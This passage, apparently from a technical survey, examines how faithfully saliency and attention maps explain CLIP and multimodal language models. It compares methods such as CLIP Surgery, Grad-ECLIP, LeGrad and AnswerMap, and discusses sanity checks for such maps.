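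The basic map shows how similar each final patch vector is to the text, but these vectors do not feed into CLIP's score. Bright patches on a boat or the water around it therefore cannot show that CLIP relied on either. In a map of what affects the score, a bright background would not necessarily be an error, since a model could recognize a boat by the surrounding water.

### Two diagnoses and a repair

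In 2022, Li and colleagues blamed the way CLIP pools the patches into a single image vector. Replacing the image encoder with DINO gave much cleaner attention maps, but the similarity maps still favoured the background. They then froze CLIP and trained new projection matrices with different kinds of pooling. The contrast was −13.9 with CLIP's own attention pooling, −4.1 with average pooling, and 16.7 with max pooling, which keeps the highest value of each vector component across all patches.

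They explained the result as a "semantic shift" in which averaging moves features between the object and the background. As evidence, they marked for each component the patch whose value was closest to the pooled value. The marks fell mostly on a few patches with max pooling but scattered with averaging, and for objects of medium size about half of the 512 components switched between object and background. This evidence is weaker than the training result, since the patch closest to an average will rarely be the one with the highest value, whatever the model has learned.

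The 2022 paper offered two remedies. ECLIP used max pooling and new projection matrices trained on 3 million captioned images, with DINO's attention maps as a guide. RCLIP inverted the map by subtracting every value from 1. On the Base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, inversion raised the average IoU from 18.4% to 36.1%, compared with 29.5% for the gradient-weighted maps of Chefer and colleagues. An inverted map contains the same information about CLIP as the original, so IoU can rise sharply without the map becoming any more faithful.

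A year later, Li and colleagues located the cause of the inversion in the attention layers instead. When they took the patch with the highest similarity to the text and looked at its attention in the last layer, most of the weight went to regions with different content. Their repair, CLIP Surgery, replaces the comparison of queries with keys by a comparison of values with values:

softmax(s·VVᵀ)V in place of softmax(s·QKᵀ)V

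Here, s is a scaling factor. A token's value vector is usually most similar to itself, then to the value vectors of tokens with similar content, so a patch showing a dog now mixes mainly with other dog patches. This change needs no training because V comes from CLIP's existing matrices.

Making this change throughout the network would disturb all the later layers, so CLIP Surgery keeps the original computation and adds a second path beside it, starting at the seventh layer. Each changed attention layer reads tokens from the original path and adds its output to the second. The user draws the map from this second path. Li and colleagues left MLPs out of it because their outputs matched the correct texts poorly. The last MLP's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the correct texts, lower than the usual similarity between an image and a wrong text.

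To reduce the noise, CLIP Surgery also removes what all the texts have in common. For each patch, it subtracts the average similarity to all the texts in a list from the similarity to each one. (The published version calculates a weighted average that gives more weight to the texts that fit the whole image best.) Two patches are enough to show the effect with equal weights:

| Patch | "dog" | "cat" | "car" | Average | "dog" minus average |
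|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Fur | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

On the map for "dog", the sky is brighter than the fur before the subtraction but darker afterwards, because the sky was similar to every text. If the list contains only one text, the average equals that text's similarity and the map is zero everywhere, so Li and colleagues subtract the features of an empty string instead.

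With the same vision transformer on PASCAL VOC, CLIP Surgery raised the contrast from −19.9 to 41.6 and the IoU from 17.4% to 55.8%. On another set of photographs, the change to the architecture raised the contrast from −16.7 to 31.2, and the subtraction added about 3 points. Changing only the attention in the last layer raised it to 29.1.

These results don't settle which diagnosis was right, because max pooling, value-to-value attention and plain inversion all turned the contrast positive. Both diagnoses also fit a simpler explanation, that CLIP wasn't trained on individual patches, and in the 2023 paper Li and colleagues attribute the misdirected attention to a lack of local supervision.

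### Starting from the matching score

The experiments of 2022 and 2023 used the first CLIP models, and later work has added both newer encoders and different ways of computing the map. Zhao and colleagues objected that similarity maps use only a forward pass, so the features they highlight may have no part in the prediction. Grad-ECLIP starts from the matching score S instead and works backwards to the last attention layer. There, the class token's attention output o is a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors v_i. Grad-ECLIP gives patch i the score

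H_i = (λ_i Σ_c w_c v_ic)⁺, with w_c = ∂S/∂o_c

The weight w_c measures how strongly component c of the output affects the matching score, and λ_i measures how well the patch's key matches the class token's query. If λ_i were the ordinary attention weight and the layer had a single head, H_i would be the attention weight times its gradient. Chefer and colleagues compute this product for each layer.

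Zhao and colleagues found that a few patches receive nearly all of CLIP's attention weight. For their maps, they therefore skip the softmax and rescale the query-key scores to lie between 0 and 1. The softmax would turn scores of 6, 5 and 0 into attention weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002, but rescaling turns them into 1, 0.83 and 0. The second patch therefore counts for much more in the map than in the model.

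This substitution makes only a small difference. The deletion test on ImageNet removes the highest-ranked parts of each image first and measures how fast accuracy falls. Grad-ECLIP scored 0.246 with λ_i and 0.254 without it (lower is better), while the gradient-weighted maps of Chefer and colleagues scored 0.336. Most of the useful signal seems to lie in the value vectors and their effect on the similarity score.

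Grad-ECLIP also gave plausible maps for verbs. The map for "holding" was bright around a person's hands, and the map for "standing" was bright around the legs, but also on some sticks in the snow behind. On a chest X-ray, the map for the original CLIP covered the whole lobe of the lung, while the map for a version fine-tuned on X-rays highlighted the abnormal area. Other researchers have examined the plausibility of such maps more systematically by comparing seven CLIP methods on paintings.

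Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, dropped the attention weights altogether and used only their gradients. For each layer l with attention table A_l, LeGrad computes

E_l = average over heads and rows of (∂s_l/∂A_l)⁺

and averages the results over all layers. If a patch has an attention weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 2, the method of Chefer and colleagues gives it 0.002, while LeGrad gives it 2. LeGrad therefore measures how much the score would rise if the model attended more to a patch, even if the model almost ignored that patch.

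LeGrad computes a separate score s_l for each layer l by averaging all the tokens that leave the layer and comparing this average with the text, so s_l also differs from CLIP's matching score. Bousselham and colleagues argue that the final representation forms gradually and that an explanation should cover all the stages. For newer models such as SigLIP, which replace the class token with a separate pooling layer, they apply that pooling layer to the tokens of each earlier layer.

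LeGrad located objects far better than other methods on OpenImages, a collection with 5,827 kinds of labelled objects. With a Base-size OpenCLIP model, its maps scored 48.4% on a point-based version of IoU, against 9.4% for the next best method, TextSpan. Part of this gap probably comes from applying a fixed threshold of 0.5 to the rescaled maps, which penalizes a map with one very bright point and a dim remainder. The test also covered only objects that were in the picture. On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, LeGrad led TextSpan by 58.7% to 40.3% on IoU, but only by 82.5% to 81.4% on average precision, which does not depend on a single threshold. When Bousselham and colleagues removed the most important regions first, the two methods were about equal.

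### Masking parts of the image or the attention

A researcher can change a model's input and run the model again instead of using gradients to estimate the effect of the change. Chen and colleagues built gScoreCAM for the convolutional versions of CLIP, basing it on ScoreCAM, an older method of this kind. The last convolutional layer in these networks produces thousands of channels, each a small grid of activations. ScoreCAM enlarges each channel to the size of the image and uses it as a mask that darkens the regions where the channel is weak. CLIP then scores each masked image against the prompt, and the score determines how much that channel contributes to the final map.

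For one version of CLIP, ScoreCAM requires 3,072 passes through the image encoder to produce a single map. Chen and colleagues developed gScoreCAM, which uses only the 300 channels with the largest average gradients and was about eight times faster in practice. They also hoped that using fewer channels would reduce noise, because CLIP's channels respond to many different things, including written words.

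On COCO, a collection of photographs with several objects each, gScoreCAM produced a correct box around the named object in 20.8% of cases. The gradient-weighted method of Chefer and colleagues reached 12.8%, but it was run on a vision transformer, so the comparison changes the model as well as the method. gScoreCAM still reached 18.6% with 300 randomly chosen channels, so most of its performance came from scoring the masked images, and choosing channels by gradient added only a little. It also transfers poorly to vision transformers. When Li and colleagues tested it on PASCAL VOC in 2023, its IoU was 48.5% with a ResNet-50 and 11.3% with a vision transformer.

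A map that localizes an object well may not show what the model used to recognize it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a tennis scene, ScoreCAM highlighted both the racket and the court, while gScoreCAM highlighted only the racket and got a higher localization score. If CLIP also used the court to recognize the racket, ScoreCAM's map was more faithful.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) applies the mask inside a vision transformer. Its method, cluster-based concept importance, sorts the patch vectors into groups of similar vectors, for instance seven groups. It then blocks one group at a time by setting the attention scores for its patches to minus infinity before the softmax, in every layer and head. The softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so the class token receives nothing from the group. A group's importance is the resulting drop in image-text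 similarity, divided by the sum of the drops for all groups.

If blocking the dog lowers the similarity from 0.30 to 0.22, and blocking either the grass or the sky lowers it to 0.29, the drops are 0.08 for the dog and 0.01 for each of the others. Each dog patch then gets an importance of 0.8, and each grass or sky patch gets 0.1. The method still relies on patch vectors, but it only needs similar patches to have similar vectors, and the vectors don't have to match any text.

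Grouping patches makes the map coarse, since every patch in a group has the same value. If a group contains both a white dog and the snow around it, the map cannot separate them. Blocking one group at a time also misses cases in which either of two regions would have been enough for the answer. For example, CLIP's similarity score might drop only slightly when either the racket or the ball is blocked, because the other is still visible.

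Agarwal and colleagues used their maps to estimate how often CLIP's mistakes come from the background. They compared the map for each wrong answer with an automatic outline of the object and attributed 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet to the background. On a set of animal photographs designed to expose reliance on backgrounds, the figure was 6.7%. Many more errors came from confusing similar classes, such as two species of ape.

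A further experiment suggests that these figures are too low. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, yet judging by the maps, only 15.6% of the errors on the new images were due to the background. Some of the drop may come from flaws in the edited images. But a familiar background can also help CLIP choose between two similar birds. Without it, CLIP may pick the wrong one even when its map is bright on the bird. That error would then be counted as one about the object, although the change of background caused it.

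### Whether a repaired map still explains CLIP

Li and colleagues reject methods that add trained layers because, they argue, such methods no longer explain the original CLIP. This rules out their own ECLIP but not CLIP Surgery, which uses only CLIP's existing parameters. Zhao and colleagues are stricter and also count changes to the architecture as departures from the original model.

The stricter standard seems right for faithfulness. CLIP Surgery leaves CLIP's answer unchanged, but it makes the map from a second path that has different attention and no MLPs. The answer still comes from the original path and depends on its MLPs and attention weights. If those weights send information from the sky to the class token, a map made with value-to-value attention can fail to show this.

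Subtracting the average also changes the map's meaning, because the map for each text then depends on the other texts in the list. Adding "wolf" to the list changes the map for "dog", even though the cosine similarity between the image and "dog" stays the same. Such a map may suit someone who wants to know why CLIP chose "dog" over the other labels, because CLIP's probabilities also depend on the whole list. It is less suitable for explaining a search engine that ranks pictures by their similarity to a single query.

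The other methods depart from the original computation in smaller ways. Grad-ECLIP uses the gradient of the real matching score but replaces the attention weights. LeGrad leaves the model unchanged but explains scores that CLIP never computes. gScoreCAM measures the real score on darkened images, and the cluster method measures it with blocked attention. CLIP's training included neither condition.

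Researchers can partly test whether such departures matter by removing the regions that a map highlights and measuring how the unmodified CLIP responds. Zhao et al. and Agarwal et al. report deletion tests of this kind on the same type of vision transformer. One column shows results for classifying ImageNet photographs, and the other shows results for finding the COCO photograph that matches a caption. Lower values mean that performance fell faster.

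| Map | ImageNet classification | COCO image search |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.383 | 0.171 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer and colleagues, 2021) | 0.336 | 0.171 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.179 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.125 |
| Cluster-based concept importance | 0.181 | 0.065 |

On ImageNet, the regions that CLIP Surgery highlights matter more to the original model than those highlighted by either attention map. When the researchers revealed the highest-ranked regions first, CLIP Surgery and Grad-ECLIP practically tied, scoring 0.383 and 0.384 (higher is better). When the text is a whole caption, CLIP Surgery loses its advantage over the attention maps and does slightly worse than the last-layer map, which is the same for every text.

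The two papers give identical figures for all the older methods, so the cluster method's lead holds only if both teams ran the test in the same way. The lead may also partly reflect the method's design, because it ranks regions by the effect of blocking them, which is close to what a deletion test measures.

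## Attention maps in models that write about images

A multimodal language model writes its answer one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token attends to the image tokens, the user's question and the answer so far. An attention map shows only the attention to the image, patch by patch.

### Choosing a token, heads and a layer

In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a common procedure to map attention in multimodal large language models (MLLMs). They took the attention weights to the image tokens from the last token of the question, the position from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. As with a vision transformer's attention map, they averaged the weights over the heads and arranged them in a grid, making one grid per layer. For example, the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 form a 24-by-24 grid.

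Other researchers make different choices at each step. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens of the answer, so its map for "a plate with a fork" would blend the plate and the fork. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) averages over layers 10 to 20 as well as heads.

Different ways of combining the attention weights can produce very different maps. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared several methods on chest X-rays that radiologists had outlined, using three versions of the medical model MedGemma. The map's brightest point fell inside the outline in 0.3% of cases with attention rollout, and in roughly 40% to 50%, depending on the version, with attention multiplied by its gradient. With raw attention, the figure was 7.2% for the original model and 42.9% for a version fine-tuned to give more consistent answers to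 reworded questions.

The choice of layer matters because layers serve different functions. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that early layers attend mostly to text, while deep layers focus on small regions that contain the evidence. In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026), Song, Li and colleagues masked layers one by one and found that image and text information combine at a few specific layers. Averaging over all layers would dilute the contribution of those few. Many researchers therefore pick the layer whose maps best match human annotations, as Liu and colleagues did for their illustrations. This selects the most plausible map, which may not come from the layer that mattered most for the answer.

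Rescaling an attention map for display can also hide how little attention the image received, just as it hides low similarities on a CLIP map. Suppose 97% of the last token's attention goes to text and 3% goes to 576 image tokens, which is an average weight of about 0.00005 per image token. Readers can't tell from the rescaled map that these weights are so small unless the image's total share is printed beside it.

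### Attention sinks and late layers

Some image tokens attract a lot of attention whatever the question is. These tokens, called attention sinks, resemble the high-norm background tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in vision transformers. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a different kind of map, plotted the centre of a model's attention map against the place the model pointed to when asked to find an object. The centre barely moved when the object changed, which the paper attributes to sinks.

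Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by dividing each map by the map for the prompt "Write a general description of the image." A sink with a weight of 0.020 under both prompts gets a value of 1. A patch whose weight rises from 0.002 to 0.006 when the user asks about it gets 3, although its weight is still much lower than the sink's. The correction can also remove real evidence. The general prompt probably draws attention to the dog in a dog photograph too, so the normalized map for a question about the dog may be too dim over the dog.

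Attention maps from late layers can miss image regions that the answer depends on, because the text tokens already hold information from the image. Suppose the model has to answer "Is the dog wearing a collar?" In layer 15, the token for "collar" might gather information from the patches around the dog's neck. In layer 25, the last token can get that information from "collar" without attending to the image. A map from layer 25 would then be dark at the neck, even though the answer depended on it.

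Mann and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image sharpened abruptly at layer 2, changed little for 28 layers and spread out again in the last layer. They describe the late maps as leftovers of perception that happened many layers earlier. The other two models they tested, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, had different patterns, so a layer that works for one model may be a poor choice for another.

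### Earlier words in the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, an image patch can also affect the final answer indirectly, by influencing an earlier word. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an officer's cap was the key evidence. A method that traced only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the words raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths, including those through "wearing" and "badge", raised it to 2nd.

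Their method, VTRACE, works somewhat like attention rollout, but over the sequence of words instead of the layers. It builds a table W of direct contributions between tokens, scales it, and adds up paths of every length:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

The factor γ sets the weight given to longer paths, which matters for interpreting *SPD-Faith Bench*. In that paper, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that attention to the image declined steadily as models reasoned. They interpret the decline as a loss of visual evidence, but it could also partly mean that the earlier words already contained the information the model needed.

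Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, treat the influence of earlier words as interference. In their example, the model had already written "plate" when it wrote "fork", and the map for "fork" also highlighted the plate. They designed Token Activation Map (TAM) to remove this interference.

TAM maps a word onto the image using the image tokens' final vectors instead of attention weights. A language model chooses its next word by comparing the current token's final vector with an output vector for every word in its vocabulary. TAM compares each image token's final vector with the output vector of the word being explained and keeps the positive values. It then subtracts a weighted average of the maps for earlier words that gives more weight to closely related words. A factor s, fitted by least squares, scales the average before it is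 subtracted.

For a simple case with one earlier word, suppose the maps have these values:

| Patch | "fork" | "plate" | "fork" minus 0.82 × "plate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 6 | 8 | −0.5, set to 0 |
| Fork | 5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Table | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The least-squares value of s is 54/66, or about 0.82. After the subtraction, only the fork is bright. A filter then removes isolated spots.

On photographs with captions, TAM improved the combined score by 8.96% over the best earlier method for one small model, and by 5.45% to 11.0% across seven models. The score is higher when a map overlaps with the named object and stays dark for words such as "the". Li and colleagues say that this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They avoided tests that remove patches because the model may then write different text. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the original response fixed and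 measuring how probable it remained.

The cleaner "fork" map may be less faithful. If the model wrote "fork" partly because it had just written "plate", the plate did influence the word "fork", and TAM subtracts that influence. TAM also shares a weakness with the similarity maps for CLIP, because it uses the final vectors of the image tokens, which do not feed into any later word.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

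Mann and colleagues tested whether focused attention goes together with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. If so, users could spot doubtful answers by looking at the maps. The 3,090 test items consisted of 1,000 questions about whether an object is present, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 on counting and spatial relations.

Two measures describe each map. Spatial entropy is low when attention falls on a few patches and high when it is spread evenly. The cluster count is the number of separate regions, beyond the main one, among the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the cluster count and −0.012 for entropy, and the confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero.

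Pooling the data may hide differences between models. When Mann and colleagues selected the most influential heads, attention explained up to 8% of the variance in correctness for PaliGemma (a weak correlation of about 0.28), but less than 1% for the other two models.

Mann and colleagues also trained classifiers on 11 features of the attention maps to predict whether an answer was correct. These reached an accuracy of 52% to 55%, which they call near chance. A deeper network that received LLaVA's attention to all 576 image tokens in all 32 layers did better, with an AUROC of 0.725 (the same measure as the AUC in the pneumothorax studies). So the attention weights contain some information about correctness, but not in a form that a person could see on a heatmap. Part of that information may only indicate what type of question the model was answering.

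Other signals predicted correctness better. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained on the vectors inside the model. Self-consistency is the share of agreement among several sampled answers, ten in this study, which makes it ten times as expensive. The AUROC values for the questions about whether an object is present were:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
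| Attention entropy and clusters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model's confidence in its output | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Self-consistency | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The probe figures should be treated with caution. A simpler probe on LLaVA's last hidden state scored only 0.620, lower than the deeper attention classifier. For each model, the paper reports exactly the same probe score on the 90 open-ended questions as on the 1,000 object questions, which is unlikely if the two were measured separately. On two further sets of questions, the probes scored between 0.721 and 0.852 but beat the model's own confidence in only three of six comparisons.

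Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, report the same correlations from the same number of samples, so their paper is not an independent replication. Their narrower conclusion covers only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

None of this shows that attention maps are unfaithful. In one failure that Mann, Xia and colleagues describe, PaliGemma said that a dog had no collar although it was clearly wearing a red one. The model's attention was tightly focused, and they conclude that it attended to the dog but misinterpreted what was there. A faithful map of that error would be bright on the dog, just like the map of a correct answer. A scattered map can also be faithful, for example when the question is whether it's raining. A map can predict whether an answer is correct only to the extent that errors come from the model relying on the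 wrong part of the image.

Many errors seem to have causes other than poor attention to the image. *Seeing but Not Believing* describes cases in which models attended to the right evidence but still answered incorrectly. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that attention to the image in the middle and late layers was equally strong whether the model named an object that was present or one it had invented.

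Mann and colleagues found that attention mattered to the answers, since masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. But hiding any 30% of a picture would probably lower accuracy somewhat, so these figures alone cannot show how well attention ranked the patches by importance.

### Attention as a measure of grounding

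An answer is well grounded if it is based on the relevant part of the image. Liu and colleagues used attention to measure grounding in eight medical models. They collected 13,962 medical images with a marked organ or lesion from more than 40 public datasets. GPT-4 wrote about 28,000 questions that required looking at the marked region, and clinicians reviewed them. For comparison, the researchers produced the same number of questions about everyday photographs.

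Liu and colleagues' main score, the attention ratio, divides the attention inside the marked box by what a box of that size would receive on average. If the box covers 10% of the image and receives 25% of the image's attention, the ratio is 2.5. All eight medical models and LLaVA-1.5, a general model, had lower ratios on medical images than on everyday photographs. Since the medical models did well on everyday photographs, they concluded that the lower ratios were due to the medical images rather than weak models.

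In this comparison, attention matched the experts' boxes less well on medical images. To conclude from this that the answers were poorly grounded, one must also assume that attention shows what the answers depended on. Liu and colleagues considered using gradients or masking instead but rejected both because they required too much computation for so many images.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested that assumption on chest X-rays. They covered each of 256 image patches in turn with grey and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. In the original MedGemma, the rank correlation between this change and raw attention was −0.098 on one dataset and +0.061 on a second, so raw attention was almost unrelated to how much each patch mattered. Covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in several places. However, two conventional chest X-ray classifiers passed the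 study's localization tests, which suggests that the images were not the problem.

The study also shows that attention maps can understate or overstate a model's grounding. For the original MedGemma, the radiologists' boxes contained 14.8% of the total effect of covering patches but only 8.7% of the attention, so the map understated the model's grounding. For Qwen3-VL, a general model, the boxes contained 3.1% of the effect but 19.8% of the attention.

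Liu and colleagues tested an intervention, VGRefine, which averages the attention of the 20 heads that best locate objects in everyday photographs. Then, in one layer, it stops the question tokens from attending to the half of the image that received less of this attention. This raised a medical model's average accuracy on four sets of questions from 65.3% to 68.4%. Attention to irrelevant patches therefore seems to have caused some of the model's errors, even if an attention map doesn't reliably show which patches an answer used.

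Five clinicians compared unlabeled pairs of maps for 20 cases, with one map from the original model and one from the model with VGRefine, shown in random order. They chose the VGRefine map as more clinically reasonable and trustworthy 76% of the time. This result measures how plausible the maps looked, not whether they helped clinicians make better decisions. VGRefine is designed to remove weak attention, which makes a map look tidier whether or not the model's answer has improved.

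Attention does not always match human judgement well. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models with people's eye movements and found that decoder attention maps matched the eye movements less closely than the models' answers did.

Some attention maps are much more faithful. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component specially trained to find visual evidence. Masking the regions this component attended to reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. Faithfulness may also vary between inputs. According to *AnswerMap*, Xurui Song and colleagues found in 2026 that often no single attended region was necessary for the answer. This would happen whenever either of two regions was enough, like the racket and the ball in the tennis example. A map that highlighted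 both could still be right.

### Asking about one strip at a time

AnswerMap needs neither attention weights nor gradients. It cuts the image into K rows and K columns and shows the model each strip on its own, with a yes-or-no question about whether the thing in the query is there. The value of a cell is the product of two probabilities of "yes":

M_ij = p_i(row) × p_j(column)

The method scores each cell by multiplying the model's scores for its row and column, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for covering one cell at a time. Because the method uses only the probabilities of two words, it also works on closed models, and the paper shows maps for GPT-6 Sol. Its main weakness is that when two objects are in different rows and columns, it also gives high scores to the two empty cells where those rows and columns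 cross.

The paper tests maps in two ways. The first asks the model to point at an object and measures how often the map ranks that place above a random one (0.5 is chance). The second deletes the top eighth of the map's cells and counts how many correct answers change, here for questions about text in photographs. The results for the smallest Qwen3-VL model tested were:

| Map | Agreement with pointing | Answers changed |
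|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% |
| Token Activation Map | 0.693 | 33.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8% |
| Attention, selected layer | 0.380 | 18.8% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% |

Attention from a single layer did better than random deletion here, but not on a second set of questions about objects and relations. Its agreement with pointing also varied by model and rose to 0.634 for the selected layer of a larger Qwen3-VL.

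The agreement test favours AnswerMap, since both the map and the pointing come from asking the model where something is. The deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, and on that test AnswerMap beat the older covering method by less than one percentage point on each of the three other models. Its clearest advantage over that method is that it needs less computation. Showing the model a strip alone reveals where it can recognize something, but it may have relied on other parts of the picture when it saw the whole.

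AnswerMap helped detect invented objects. Of 4,006 answers that an object was present, 223 were wrong, and the map's highest value distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.833. This may work for much the same reason as self-consistency, because the method queries the model about the same object 16 more times.

The researchers also gave the model a close-up of the map's brightest region before it answered. This corrected half of its 42 wrong answers in a set of 500 questions but made 4% of its correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%. A random close-up lowered accuracy to 89.0%.

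## Sanity checks on whether a map depends on the model and the prompt

An explanation map should change when the model or the question changes. Sanity checks test this by changing one thing at a time: the model's weights, the labels in its training data, the image, or the class or text prompt.

Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known of these tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), when most image classifiers were convolutional networks. They noticed that some popular maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes. An edge detector uses no trained model, but people can easily mistake its outline of a bird for evidence that a classifier recognized the bird by its shape.

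### Randomizing weights and labels

The weight test starts with a trained model, an image and a fixed class. The researcher computes a map, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computes the map again. The researcher repeats this for one more layer at a time, back to the first, until nothing the model learned remains. After each step, the researcher compares the new map with the original, usually by correlating their values. A method fails if its map still closely resembles the original once the model's answers are arbitrary.

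Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The plain gradient maps and the Grad-CAM maps both changed. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a late layer by their average gradients and keeps the positive part of the sum. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomized the higher layers.

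For the label test, the researcher shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a shoe may carry the label "coat", and trains a second model with the same architecture until it has memorized them. In the 2018 experiments, these models exceeded 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researcher then compares both models' maps for the same new images. If the maps are similar, the method fails, because only the model trained on the correct labels has learned anything general about the classes. The test takes a lot of compute for large pretrained models. For CLIP, it would mean training on hundreds of millions of images with the wrong captions.

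### The 2026 scaling study

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 networks, including a Base-size and a Large-size vision transformer, mainly to see whether larger models give maps that fit human outlines better. They used photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays. The larger models' maps mostly did not fit better. In 90 statistical comparisons between models of different sizes, the largest model scored best in 11, smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference.

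For the sanity checks, they drew 32 pet photographs at random in each of three runs. In the weight test, they reinitialized ten randomly chosen layers and calculated

degradation = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the maps from the original and the altered model. A degradation of 0 means that the pattern stayed the same, and a value near 1 means that almost no linear relation remained.

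The input test shuffled the pixels of each photograph and measured the distance between the maps made before and after shuffling. Shuffling keeps every brightness value but leaves no animal to highlight, so a map that hardly changes is suspect.

The study covered five methods. Besides plain gradients and Grad-CAM, it included integrated gradients, which averages the gradients while the image fades in from a baseline such as a black picture, then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. GradientSHAP is a similar method that adds noise and samples several baselines. Feature permutation exchanges a patch with the same patch in other images and records how the model's performance changes. The results for the two transformers were:

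| Method | Degradation, Base | Degradation, Large | Change after pixel shuffling, Base | Change after pixel shuffling, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.832 | 0.785 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.693 | 0.571 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Feature permutation | 0.929 | 0.880 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

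Cedro and Chlebus set no threshold for passing, but they describe the degradation as generally high for the transformers, and by that standard all five methods passed the weight test. Grad-CAM passed least clearly, with a degradation of 0.571 on the Large model, which corresponds to an average absolute correlation of 0.43 between the maps before and after the weights were changed.

No method clearly passed the input test on the transformers, but the distances are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the map. Swapping the values of two patches reverses their order, yet the distance is only 0.0014 if the values are 0.001 and 0.002, compared with 0.14 if they are 0.1 and 0.2. The study also reports an effect size, which was small or negligible in 24 of 30 cases across the transformers and four convolutional networks. Cedro and Chlebus still conclude that maps generally depend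 on the structure of the image, but they base this on a pretrained ResNet-50, whose plain-gradient maps changed by 0.082.

Grad-CAM's zeros may occur because the researchers applied it to a normalization layer in the last block. If the model classifies from the class token, the patch tokens at that layer have zero gradients, as they do at the end of CLIP's image encoder. Maps that rely on those gradients would have tiny values, so the distance between two of them would also be tiny.

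The weight test also has limits. Ten layers are a smaller share of a larger network, so the Large transformer's maps may degrade less simply because more of the network remained intact. GradientSHAP and feature permutation involve chance, so their maps could differ between runs on the same unaltered model. Repeating the maps without changing any weights would show how much of the degradation comes from chance. None of the five methods uses attention weights or text-image similarity, so the results cannot show whether maps based on either would pass.

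### Checking a method with trained weights of its own

Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2024) checked *T-TAME*, which adds a small trainable network to an already trained classifier. This network takes the outputs of the classifier's last three blocks and produces a map for each class.

They ran two weight tests with a Base-size vision transformer. When they randomized the classifier from its output down to its first layer, the map changed abruptly and ended up looking very little like the original. When they kept the classifier intact and randomized the added network instead, the map looked increasingly like random noise. Both results are what we would hope for, but each comes from a single image that they judged by eye.

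The test on the classifier is also easier to pass than it seems. The added network learned from the outputs of a trained classifier, and a randomized classifier produces outputs unlike any in that training data. Almost any trained network would give different results on such inputs. It would be more informative to retrain the added network for the randomized classifier before comparing the maps.

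The order of randomization is also a problem, because randomizing the classifier's final layer alone can't change T-TAME's map for a fixed class. That layer comes after the blocks T-TAME uses. The map changes at that step only if the classifier now favours another class and the researcher maps that class instead.

Ntrougkas and colleagues cite earlier papers in which the other methods in their comparison passed sanity checks, most of which studied convolutional networks. Those results may not hold for transformers. For example, when Grad-CAM is applied to ViTs, as in the scaling study, it has to use token vectors instead of the convolutional channels it was designed for.

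### Changing the class or the prompt

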